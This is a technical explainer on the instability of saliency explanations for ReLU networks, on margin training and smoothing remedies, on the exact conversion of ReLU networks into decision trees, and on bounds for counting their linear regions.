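Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to photographs that were too small to see and kept the network's label the same, but altered its saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the score. They used 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Randomly shifting every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels replaced, on average, more than 70 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels. Deliberate attacks changed the maps more, and one moved the importance from a truck to a cloud above it. But the random shifts left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so the 70 per cent figure exaggerates what a viewer would notice.

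Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring this fragility with the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest ratio, within a small neighbourhood, of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. For a region's exact coefficients, the estimate depends on the margin and the size of the jump in the coefficients at the boundary. At (0.9, 0.11), the boundary is 0.007 away and the coefficients change by (2, 2) across it, a vector of length 2.83, so the ratio is about 400. If no boundary lay within the neighbourhood, the ratio would be zero.

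In one example, a network gave a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.7308 for its class and an almost indistinguishable copy 0.7307, but the two saliency maps looked very different. LIME and similar methods were generally less stable than gradients, as they were in the nearest-neighbour comparison by Chu and colleagues.

An attacker can even choose the new explanation. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues adjusted one image until its explanation resembled that of another, while penalising any change in the network's output. For example, they gave a picture of a dog the explanation for a picture of a cat. The attack worked on six explanation methods without changing any classifications, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

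The search relies on how the gradient changes with the input, but a ReLU network's gradient is constant inside each region. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search and then tested the finished images on the original network. They also prove that the direction of a softplus network's gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved and to β, which sets how sharply softplus bends. Softplus approaches ReLU as β grows, so the bound becomes infinite for ReLU.

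*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says these attacks can change an explanation by an arbitrarily large amount. That can't be true of the plain gradients of a fixed ReLU network, because the network has finitely many linear formulas. In the worked network, no two sets of coefficients are more than 4 apart.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how sharply their activation functions bent. On all the image datasets they tested, sharper functions gave grainier gradients. The grainy look of saliency maps therefore comes at least partly from the function the network computes, and a method that removes the grain afterwards explains a smoother function than the network's own.

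### Training for larger margins

The most direct remedy is to train a network so that its data points lie further from the boundaries. Maximising the margin itself works poorly, because only the nearest neuron affects it at any moment. Lee and colleagues instead add a penalty for every neuron, in a method called ROLL (robust local linearity):

‖∇z‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|)

The first term favours gentle slopes, the second pushes each pre-activation at least 1 away from zero, and C sets the balance between them. The researchers tested ROLL on MNIST and on identifying speakers from recorded vowels. They tuned the speaker networks on the test data, so their reported accuracies are probably too high.

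| Task | Training | Accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 |
| Digits | ROLL | 98% | 0.0092 |
| Digits | ROLL, allowing lower accuracy | 97% | 0.0297 |
| Speakers | Ordinary | 98% | 0.00006 |
| Speakers | ROLL | 98% | 0.00021 |
| Speakers | ROLL, allowing lower accuracy | 97% | 0.00125 |

On the digits, the median margin grew about 15-fold with no loss of accuracy and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. The margins are still small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.0092 is a change of just over two of the usual 255 grey levels in a single pixel. The 10,000 test images fell into 9,986 different regions at 98 per cent accuracy and 8,523 at 97 per cent, so most images still had their own formula. In the less accurate network, some images of 1 and 7 shared a region.

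The gains were much smaller on a realistic network. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on Caltech-256, which contains photographs in 256 classes. With about 270,000 input values per image, they could only approximate the penalty, and computing margins was impractical. Instead, they searched for the largest change in the gradient when each pixel's value changed by up to 8/256. ROLL reduced the median of this change by about 6 per cent, from 1,118 to 1,047, and barely changed accuracy.

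Margin training produces a new network, so it can't stabilise the explanations of a network already in use. It is also slower than ordinary training. On MNIST, a training step took about 20 times as long with the full penalty and about twice as long with the approximate penalty.

### Averaging, smoothing and merging

Other remedies change the explanation instead of the network. SmoothGrad adds random noise to an input many times and averages the gradients. In the worked network, normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives average coefficients of about (−3.11, 0.89) at (0.9, 0.11) and (−2.89, 1.11) at (0.9, 0.09). The gap between the two explanations shrinks from 2.83 to 0.32. But neither set of coefficients matches any region's linear model, and the first gives x2 an effect of 0.89 where its true effect is zero.

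*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast a SmoothGrad explanation can change. The limit is proportional to the network's largest gradient divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and doesn't depend on the number of features. More noise therefore makes the explanation more stable, but also makes it depend on inputs further away. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses noise to guarantee that no change within a certain radius alters the smoothed map, but this guarantee doesn't cover the network's own coefficients.

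Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar effect by computing the explanation from a copy of the network that uses softplus instead of ReLU. They prove that, for a network with one layer, this equals averaging over a particular kind of noise. The softplus method takes one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50.

Merging similar regions, as Sudjianto and colleagues do, gives up exactness to remove the boundaries inside each group, but the boundaries between groups remain.

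In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) compared several ways of changing the network or its training. They measured how much an attacker could change a saliency map without changing the output much, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal). The table gives some of their results for ResNet50, a common image network, on ten ImageNet classes.

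| Remedy | Accuracy | Sensitivity to attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 84% | 0.11 |
| Training on attacked images | 78% | 0.21 |
| Smooth activation, then training | 75% | 0.10 |
| Training, then smooth activation | 10% | 0.00 |

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, so raising it adds no computation, while the gradient penalty made training about four times slower. On an image transformer, the larger learning rate lowered sensitivity only from 0.11 to 0.07, because the network was already fairly stable without it.

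Dombrowski and colleagues keep the ReLU network for predictions and use a softplus copy only for explanations, so accuracy doesn't fall. But with as much smoothing as in the last row of the table, that copy would classify no better than chance.

These results don't show that a larger learning rate widens the regions. Mehrpanah and colleagues take gradients of the log-probabilities, and these gradients vary inside a region even though the exact coefficients for the scores are constant there. Their supporting proof also assumes a smooth loss, which a ReLU network doesn't have.

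### Whether the explanation is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a saliency method can produce fragile maps while correctly measuring the network's sensitivity at each input, because that sensitivity differs between the two inputs. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) similarly notes that instability may only reflect variation in the local decision boundary. In the worked network, x2 stops mattering once z2 switches on, and an explanation that hid this would be wrong. Stability alone is also easy to achieve. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that minimising only an explanation's sensitivity produces the same trivial explanation for every input.

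This defence works for the exact input, but people usually want to apply an explanation to other inputs too. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the network, it must be inaccurate for some input nearby. How much this matters depends on how far the input moves. The formula from (0.9, 0.11) predicts a score of 0.40 whatever the value of x2. The error is only 0.02 at x2 = 0.09, but it grows to 0.20 at x2 = 0. The formula can therefore be used to predict the effect of a tiny change, even across a boundary, but not to claim that x2 is irrelevant.

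A more serious problem is that coefficients can describe behaviour that never appears on real inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that if realistic data occupy only a thin surface within the input space, someone can choose the network's gradients in directions pointing off that surface without changing its output anywhere on the surface. Suppose x1 and x2 were equal in all real data. Adding 5(x1 − x2) to the score would then leave every real output unchanged, but it would change the coefficients of x1 and x2 in every formula by 5 and −5. The new coefficients would describe the network accurately but would not help explain how it treats real cases.

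Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones, and should use the exact coefficients. Someone who wants to learn about what the network models, such as credit risk, needs the influences that persist across similar cases, and may reasonably accept an averaged or merged explanation. Anyone who gives the exact coefficients to other people should at least add the margin and the formula on the other side of the nearest boundary. At (0.9, 0.11), recipients would then see that x2 starts to matter as soon as it falls below 0.1.

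## Building the equivalent decision tree

The recursion that gives the exact formula for one input can also build a decision tree that covers every input. For one input, the activation pattern is known, so the recursion runs once. To build the tree, the recursion runs for every possible pattern, and the tree's tests determine which pattern a given input has.

### The construction

Aytekin's algorithm gives the tree one level for each hidden neuron, and the tests on that level check whether the neuron is on. A first-layer neuron already computes a weighted sum of the input features, so its test needs no translation. A later neuron computes a weighted sum of other neurons' outputs, and the algorithm has to rewrite its test in terms of the original input. It does so with what Aytekin calls the effective weight matrix. This is the matrix Aₖ of the recursion, with the constants cₖ folded in by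 means of an extra feature that always equals 1. The steps are:

1. Set A₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁.
2. At the root, test whether the first entry of A₁x + c₁ is above zero, and add a branch for each answer. Test the second entry on the next level, and continue until every neuron in the layer has a level.
3. Each path now fixes the states of all the neurons in the layer. Put these states on the diagonal of D₁ and use the recursion to compute A₂ and c₂ separately for each path.
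4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other hidden layers, using each path's own matrix.
5. After the last hidden layer, update the matrix once more and store the resulting formula for the score at the leaf.

In the levels for first-layer neurons, all nodes on the same level have the same test. From the second layer on, the tests differ between paths because they depend on which neurons in earlier layers are on. Neurons within a layer can be tested in any order, since they don't affect one another. A network with N hidden ReLU neurons gives a tree with N levels of tests and 2ᴺ leaves.

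Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) had already built such trees for ReLU classifiers in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*. They turned each hidden layer into a binary tree that outputs a list of the neurons that are on.

The example network has three hidden neurons, so its full tree has eight leaves. The root tests x1 − x2 > 0, and both nodes on the second level test x1 + x2 − 1 > 0. The third level has four different tests, one for each combination of states in the first layer. For example, if z1 is on and z2 is off, D₁ has 1 and 0 on its diagonal. This removes z2 from the sum and leaves z3 = x1 − x2 − 0.5.

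| z1 | z2 | Test for z3 | Score if the test fails | Score if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.5 > 0 | 1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 − x2 − 0.5 > 0 | 1 | 2 − 2x1 + 2x2 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 − 1.5 > 0 | 1 | 4 − 2x1 − 2x2 |
| on | on | 2x1 − 1.5 > 0 | 1 | 4 − 4x1 |

The input (0.9, 0.4) passes all three tests and reaches the leaf 4 − 4x1, which gives 0.4 as before. The leaf with a score of 2 belongs to the one pattern that no input can produce. The algorithm creates this leaf anyway, since it branches at every neuron without checking whether both outcomes are possible.

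### Proof that the tree equals the network

Orfanos and Lelis give a full proof, by induction over layers, in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*. In the notation used here, they prove that when an input x reaches the tests for layer k, the expression Aₖx + cₖ on its path equals the network's pre-activations for x in that layer.

For the first layer, the tree's A₁x + c₁ and the network's pre-activations are both W₁x + b₁ by definition. Now suppose the two also match at layer k. The tree's tests then compare the network's pre-activations with zero, so x follows the branches that match the neurons' states, and its path has the correct matrix Dₖ. Multiplying the pre-activations by Dₖ has the same effect as applying ReLU, so Dₖ(Aₖx + cₖ) is the layer's output. The network multiplies this output by Wₖ₊₁ and adds bₖ₊₁ to get its next pre-activations.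 The tree does the same to get Aₖ₊₁x + cₖ₊₁, so the two also match at layer k + 1.

At the last layer, the expression is the leaf's formula and the pre-activation is the network's score, so the formula equals the score. Each test has exactly one answer for a given input, so every input reaches exactly one leaf. The proof uses no data, so the tree matches the network on every input, including those far from the training examples.

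*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, by Villani and McBurney, proves the same result using half-spaces. A neuron is on when the previous layer's outputs lie in a certain half-space, and the proof translates this condition back, one layer at a time, into a condition on the input. The theorem holds despite a slip in the proof, which pairs each vertex of the tree with one neuron. A neuron corresponds to a whole level of vertices. In the worked tree, for example, z3 accounts for four.

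On a computer, rounding can send an input that lies almost exactly on a boundary down the wrong branch. This barely changes the score, because neighbouring formulas give the same value on their shared boundary. Monke and colleagues found that the outputs of their networks and trees matched to within machine precision.

### From scores to classes

An exact classifier needs further tests because the class can change inside a region. For two classes, Orfanos and Lelis add one level that compares the score with the threshold.

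In the worked network, the extra test is y > 0.5, and it turns eight leaves into 16. Five of the eight formulas are constants, so the test has only one possible answer at each of them, and five of the new leaves are unnecessary. Dropping the unreachable leaf as well leaves 10. Four of these are the leaves with a score of 1, whose class is high. The other six come from splitting the three sloping regions, where the class is high under these conditions and low otherwise:

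- x1 − x2 < 0.75, if z1 and z3 are on and z2 is off
- x1 + x2 < 1.75, if z2 and z3 are on and z1 is off
- x1 < 0.875, if all three are on

The third condition alone is the one-test surrogate, and the other two correct its errors in the small triangles. Seven of the 10 leaves are labeled "high", so a smaller exact classifier may exist.

With several classes, each leaf has one formula per class, and the tree must find which one gives the highest score. Orfanos and Lelis compare the first two scores, then the larger of the two with the third, and so on. The difference between two affine formulas is affine, so each comparison is another oblique test, and ten classes add nine levels. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* likewise uses the output layer's scores to assign an action to each leaf.

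### Aytekin's examples

Aytekin trained a small network to compute y = x² from 5,000 values of x spaced evenly between −2.5 and 2.5. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons and uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.3 instead of setting them to zero. The construction is the same as for ReLU, except that Dₖ contains 0.3 for a neuron that is off.

Four hidden neurons give 16 leaves. With a single input feature, every test reduces to comparing x with a number, so contradictions are easy to spot. The first two tests are x < −1.16 and x < 0.32. An input that passes the first must also pass the second, and the thresholds on the later levels then rule out all but one leaf. Removing the impossible branches leaves five formulas:

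| Inputs | Formula | Value at upper end | Next formula's value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 | −0.23 | −0.24 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| x above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 | | |

Neighbouring pieces differ by at most 0.01 where they meet, as expected from rounding to two decimals. Aytekin points out that the breakpoints are not symmetrical around zero, so the network does not reproduce the symmetry of x², and that the outer pieces continue as straight lines and become inaccurate further out. The formulas also show two other errors. The network's output is negative between about −0.12 and 0.21, and its slope falls from 2.37 to 0.55 at x = 0.32, although the slope of x² always rises.

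The second network has the same hidden layers but takes two features and separates two interlocking crescents of points, known as half-moons. The full classification tree would have 32 leaves. Aytekin's cleaned tree has 16, some of which contain no training data.

Aytekin compares the cleaned trees with the networks by size and the computation they require. For the trees, the figures for comparisons and arithmetic are averages per input.

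| Model | Parameters | Comparisons | Multiplications and additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² tree | 14 | 2.6 | 2 |
| x² network | 13 | 4 | 16 |
| Half-moon tree | 39 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Half-moon network | 15 | 5 | 25 |

The x² tree stores four thresholds and two numbers for each of its five formulas, which makes 14. The half-moon tree has 13 distinct tests with three numbers each, which makes 39. Both trees store more numbers than their networks but do less arithmetic per input, because an input follows only one path.

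The saving on half-moons is probably smaller than the table suggests. Each neuron in that network has two inputs, so it needs two multiplications and two additions, and the five neurons need 20 operations in total. At four operations each, 4.1 tests need 16.4. Aytekin expects trees to save computation more generally because their tests apply directly to the input, which usually has fewer features than a hidden layer has neurons. Many image networks don't fit that pattern. The clothing classifiers of Chu and colleagues had 784 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, so each test after the first layer would take far more computation than the neuron it replaces.

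### Trees as control policies

Orfanos and Lelis used the conversion to write programs that control simulated robots. A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the current state, and a tree with linear leaves expresses a policy as if-then-else statements and formulas. Their method, RES (ReLU Synthesizer), uses actor-critic training, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions while another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. RES converts only the actor into a tree, so the actor can be small while the critic stays large.

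The simplest example is Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up the hill and must first roll back to gain speed. An actor with one hidden neuron gives a tree with one test and two formulas. Orfanos and Lelis noticed that velocity dominates both the test and one of the formulas, and simplified the program to a single rule that accelerates the car in the direction it is already moving. The original program earned an average reward of 92.8 and the simplified one earned 92.2. A reward of 90 counts as solving the task.

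They also tested RES on eight harder tasks, using actors with six hidden neurons. The main competitor, π-PRL, trains a decision tree of the same depth directly. The table gives average rewards over 100 episodes, and higher is better.

| Task | π-PRL | RES, 6 neurons | RES, 32 neurons, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −5.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 |
| Walker2D | 5,178 | 4,797 | 5,238 |
| Hopper | 3,535 | 3,715 | 3,749 |
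| HalfCheetah | 10,773 | 7,741 | 11,428 |
| Ant | 5,680 | 4,263 | 5,665 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 366 | 271 |
| BipedalWalker | 274 | 297 | 301 |
| Pendulum | −145 | −137 | −142 |

Orfanos and Lelis write that RES beats π-PRL on six of the eight tasks, but the six-neuron trees beat it on only five, since π-PRL is also ahead on Walker2D. Several of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. RES clearly takes less computation to train, because π-PRL has to evaluate a number of branches that grows exponentially with depth, while RES trains an ordinary network and converts it afterwards.

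RES could also use actors with 32 neurons because Orfanos and Lelis kept only the branches that the policy used while running. The full trees would have more than four billion leaves. The pruned trees are no longer guaranteed to match the network on inputs that would take other branches. Orfanos and Lelis estimate the depth of the pruned trees at 8 to 12 by taking the logarithm of the number of activation patterns used. That corresponds to roughly 190 to 5,000 leaves, so the best-performing programs are long. RES also can't produce programs with loops, and the user has to choose the size of the actor in advance.

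### Sharing branches and comparing networks

Different paths in a tree can end in the same formula, as they do at four leaves of the worked tree. In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) let such paths share a node, which produces a graph without cycles that they call a typed affine decision structure. Once the unreachable leaf is removed, the worked network needs four end nodes for its score and two, high and low, for its class.

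Schlüter and colleagues derive the structure by symbolic execution, a software-testing technique that runs a program on variables instead of numbers. At each step, it tracks the layers still to be executed, the affine formula so far and the conditions met so far. An affine layer updates the formula, and a ReLU creates two cases, one where it is on and one where it is off. This gives the same tests and leaves as Aytekin's algorithm, and they prove that the resulting structure computes the same function as the network.

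Their structures can also be added, subtracted and chained like functions. Subtracting one network's structure from another's shows exactly where the two networks differ and by how much. Schlüter and colleagues tried this on two networks trained on a continuous version of XOR, whose output should be high when exactly one of two inputs is high. The networks' scores differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the input square. But the networks agreed on the class there, and disagreed mainly along the borders between the classes. A comparison can take a lot of computation, since the size of the combined structure may be as large as the product of the two originals' sizes.

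In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) apply the method to handwritten digits. They restrict the structure to the neighbourhood of an image and describe exactly which small changes alter the predicted digit. They first reduce the number of input dimensions, because the structures don't yet scale as well as the best verification tools.

### Other architectures

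The construction works for any network whose output is affine once the answers to finitely many affine tests are fixed.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. If the layer computes h + W·ReLU(h), its effective matrix for a fixed pattern is I + WD, where I is the identity matrix. The tree needs no extra tests for this. It also needs none for normalisation that rescales values by fixed amounts, because the neighbouring weights can absorb the rescaling. Aytekin says that popular normalisation layers are linear, but those in transformers are not, because they divide by the size of the current signal.

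A convolutional layer slides a filter across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Monke and colleagues write this as multiplication by one large matrix that repeats the filter's weights for every position and has zeros in most other entries. Each position counts as a separate neuron with its own test. A single 3 × 3 filter on an image of 28 × 28 pixels has 26 × 26 positions, so it adds 676 levels to the tree.

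Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, and the tree finds it by comparing pairs of values. A 2 × 2 window has six pairs, but three comparisons are enough if the larger value from each is compared with the next value. The path through the tree shows which value is largest, and later layers use only that value.

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and feeds its outputs back in at the next step. For a sequence of fixed length, Aytekin unrolls it into an ordinary network with a copy of each neuron for every step, as do Monke and colleagues. With ten neurons and 20 steps, the tree has 200 levels. This method doesn't cover LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network that multiplies the outputs of two layers. Villani and McBurney show that such products lead to higher-order formulas, so the leaves are no longer linear.

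Activation functions with more than two pieces give each node more than two branches. Aytekin's derivation multiplies by the slope of the current piece, which is enough for ReLU and leaky ReLU because each of their pieces lies on a line through the origin. Other piecewise linear functions also need a constant for each piece, which Monke and colleagues add.

### Why smooth activations need infinitely many branches

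Aytekin's claim to cover any activation function relies on this rule of one branch per piece. ReLU multiplies every positive pre-activation by 1, so they can all share one branch. A smooth function such as Swish multiplies each pre-activation by a different amount, so it would need a separate branch for every value. Aytekin concedes that this "might not be a useful result" and suggests approximating smooth functions with a few straight pieces.

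The approximation makes the tree finite but much larger than a ReLU network's. Ten ReLU neurons give 1,024 leaves before pruning, while ten neurons with eight pieces each give more than a billion.

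## Estimating how large the exact rewriting will be

The full tree for N hidden neurons has 2ᴺ leaves, but inputs reach only one leaf per region. The number of regions therefore determines the length of the list of linear models and the number of leaves left after the unreachable ones are removed. A rough estimate takes a minute and shows whether a conversion is worth attempting.

### One hidden layer

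In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a flat boundary, which is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two and a hyperplane in general. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* credits Zaslavsky (1975) with the proof that n such boundaries divide a space with d inputs into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

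The case of two inputs shows where the formula comes from. If k lines already cross the plane, a new line meets each of them at most once, so the crossings divide the new line into at most k + 1 segments. Each segment splits one region in two. Starting from an undivided plane, n lines therefore create at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) regions, which equals 1 + n + C(n, 2).

Lines reach this maximum if no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. Random weights satisfy this condition with probability 1, so the formula gives the exact count over the whole input space for almost every one-layer network. A limited domain, such as the unit square, may contain fewer regions.

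For 64 neurons, the formula gives:

| Inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 2,081 |
| 10 | about 184 billion |
| 64 or more | 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

With at least as many inputs as neurons, every pattern can occur and the full tree has no unreachable leaves.

### The sawtooth

Additional layers can create far more regions from the same number of neurons. Consider a layer of two neurons whose outputs combine, for x between 0 and 1, into

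t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Up to x = 0.5, only the first term contributes, and t(x) = 2x rises from 0 to 1. After that, t(x) = 2 − 2x falls back to 0. The layer folds the interval in half and stretches each half over the full range from 0 to 1.

A second layer with the same weights computes t(t(x)). As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) covers the range from 0 to 1 twice, so the second layer produces two peaks and four linear pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces. After ten layers, or 20 neurons, the output is a sawtooth with 512 teeth and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, whose slopes alternate between 1,024 and −1,024.

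All 1,024 pieces have different formulas. Since each leaf holds only one formula, any exact tree with linear leaves needs at least 1,024 of them. By comparison, a single layer of 20 neurons with one input produces at most 21 pieces.

### Bounds for deep networks

*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) showed that very deep networks can have many more regions than one-layer networks of the same size. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, strengthened the result by folding every input separately. With d inputs and n neurons per layer, each input gets ⌊n/d⌋ neurons (n/d rounded down), which fold it that many times. Each layer before the last therefore multiplies the number of copies by ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ, and the last layer cuts every copy into as many regions as a one-layer network would have. For L layers,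 the largest possible number of regions is at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) · [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)]

*Bounding and Counting* replaces ⌊n/d⌋ with ⌊n/d⌋ + 1 if every layer has at least 3d neurons. It also shows that with one input and at least three neurons per layer, the maximum number of linear regions is exactly (n + 1)ᴸ.

The simplest upper bound is 2ᴺ, the number of conceivable patterns. A tighter one, which Montúfar published in 2017, applies the one-layer formula to each layer and multiplies the results. *Bounding and Counting* improves on it by taking into account that neurons that are off remove dimensions from a layer's output. Its bound is the sum of

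C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L for which each j_l is at most d, at most n_l, and at most n_k − j_k for every earlier layer k.

For the worked network, the 2017 bound is 4 × 2 = 8 and the improved bound is 7, which is the actual number of regions. The 2017 bound is higher because it counts the one impossible pattern, in which z3 is on while z1 and z2 are off.

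The improved bound also shows that narrow early layers limit the total number of regions. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, as for small images of digits, and 22 neurons in two layers. With 5 neurons in the first layer and 17 in the second, the bound is 35,443 regions. In the opposite order, it is about 4.2 million. *Bounding and Counting* reports exact counts for trained digit classifiers of this size, and those counts followed a similar pattern as the widths changed.

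Depth doesn't always add regions. With N neurons and at least N input dimensions, a single layer can produce 2ᴺ regions, more than the same neurons can produce when split into several layers of equal width.

### Typical networks

The bounds describe the most complicated function that a network could compute, and ordinary networks are far simpler. For two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, the figures are:

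| Quantity | Regions |
|---|---|
| Conceivable patterns, 2⁹⁶ | about 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Upper bound on the maximum | 148 million |
| Lower bound on the maximum | 44 million |
| Typical count with random initial weights | about 4,600 |

The last figure comes from Hanin and Rolnick, who prove that the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)ᵈ/d! when the number of neurons, N, is at least the number of inputs, d, and at most 2ᴺ otherwise. T is a constant that depends on how steep the neurons' pre-activations are and how tightly the biases cluster. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula.

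The theorem applies to networks whose weights and biases are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and in which no two neurons share weights, which excludes convolutional layers. It also requires limits on the neurons' gradients and on how concentrated the biases are. Wide networks with standard initial weights meet these conditions, but training could cause the conditions to fail, so Hanin and Rolnick tested trained networks experimentally.

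Along a line through the input space, a neuron adds a boundary each time its pre-activation crosses zero. To cross zero many times, the pre-activation must rise and fall repeatedly, which takes either very steep slopes or a bias within a small range. The sawtooth network has both, but networks with random weights rarely do, so their counts are low. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar sawtooth network, and most of its pieces disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues point out that sufficiently small changes to the weights preserve every region, but in a sawtooth with pieces about a thousandth of a unit wide, those changes must be very small.

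Hanin and Rolnick trained the network with 96 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. It started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The count rose over 2,000 passes through the data but stayed within a small multiple of the starting value. It rose more when there was more to memorise. For networks trained on digit images, they counted regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The counts began near N²/2, dipped slightly and recovered over 20 passes. Randomising some of the labels added only a few regions.

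These results suggest a rule of thumb, which is to apply the one-layer formula to the total number of neurons and ignore how they are arranged. It works well on several networks whose regions someone has counted, and fails badly on the sawtooth:

| Network | Neurons | Inputs | Estimate | Actual regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked network | 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Aytekin's network for x² | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
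| Chu and colleagues' network for points in the plane | 22 | 2 | 254 | at least 266 |
| Hanin and Rolnick's network before training | 96 | 2 | 4,657 | about 4,600 |
| Sawtooth | 20 | 1 | 21 | 1,024 |

The third row shows that the estimate isn't an upper limit for networks with several layers.

More recent counts also support the rule. In *On the number of linear regions in a Rectified Network*, a master's thesis from 2025–2026, Montens converted trained networks to trees, removed the unreachable branches and counted the leaves. On half-moons, which have two inputs, the count grew roughly as N^1.99 for one layer and N^2.15 for five. At 50 neurons, the fitted curves give about 1,350 regions for one layer and 1,930 for five. The one-layer figure is slightly too high, since the maximum is 1,276, but depth evidently adds only tens of per cent on this data. On the iris flower data, which have four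 inputs, the exponents were between 4.2 and 4.4 for networks of up to about 23 neurons.

Montens also derives a formula for the average count, 2·[C(N−1, 0) + … + C(N−1, d)], by assuming normally distributed weights and wide layers. This formula can't be right even for one layer, because it gives eight regions for three neurons and two inputs, while three lines divide a plane into at most seven. The derivation treats the bias as an extra input and also counts regions where that input is negative, although it always equals 1. For large networks with few inputs, the result is nearly twice the correct one.

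The typical number of regions is low only when the network has few inputs. For 96 neurons, the rule of thumb gives 3.5 million regions with four inputs, about 13 trillion with ten, and 2⁹⁶ with 96 or more. Listing every region is therefore realistic for a small controller or a model with a handful of features, but not for a typical image classifier. Monke and colleagues also acknowledge that their conversion may not scale to image tasks.

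### Regions that contain real data

A list that covers only the regions reached by a data set has at most one formula per record, regardless of the network's size. It is much shorter than the data set only if many records share a pattern.

Most did in Chu and colleagues' 10-neuron image classifiers, but few did in Sudjianto and colleagues' 160-neuron credit network or Lee and colleagues' digit networks.

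The line counts help explain why images so rarely share a region. Hanin and Rolnick found that a line through the origin and a digit image crosses about as many regions as the network has neurons, both before and after training. Two images are therefore likely to have at least one boundary between them, and more neurons make this likelier. Very long training may partly offset this by leaving fewer boundaries near the data. Without such training, a list of the regions that contain data will probably be about as long as the data set for a network with hundreds of neurons.

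### How hard it is to count regions exactly

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions of a region in the literature. Two count activation patterns, either all patterns or only those whose regions have full dimension. The other four count pieces of the network's function and differ in whether a piece must be convex or connected.

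Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This does not contradict the one-layer formula, which is exact only if the boundaries have no special alignment. In the proof's hard cases, every boundary passes through the origin and the weights encode a graph.

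With two or more hidden layers, deciding whether the function has more than one piece is NP-hard. With three or more, estimating the number of pieces to within a factor of 2ᵈ is also NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula with d variables into a network with d inputs. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the network outputs zero everywhere and has one piece. Each satisfying assignment adds 2ᵈ pieces around one corner of a cube. An algorithm that could distinguish 1 piece from 2ᵈ + 1 or more could therefore determine whether the formula has a solution.

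These results for deeper networks apply only to the four definitions based on the function. They limit how well anyone can estimate in advance the size of the smallest equivalent tree, which needs at least one leaf for each distinct formula. They leave open whether it is equally hard to estimate the number of activation patterns, which determines the size of the tree built neuron by neuron.

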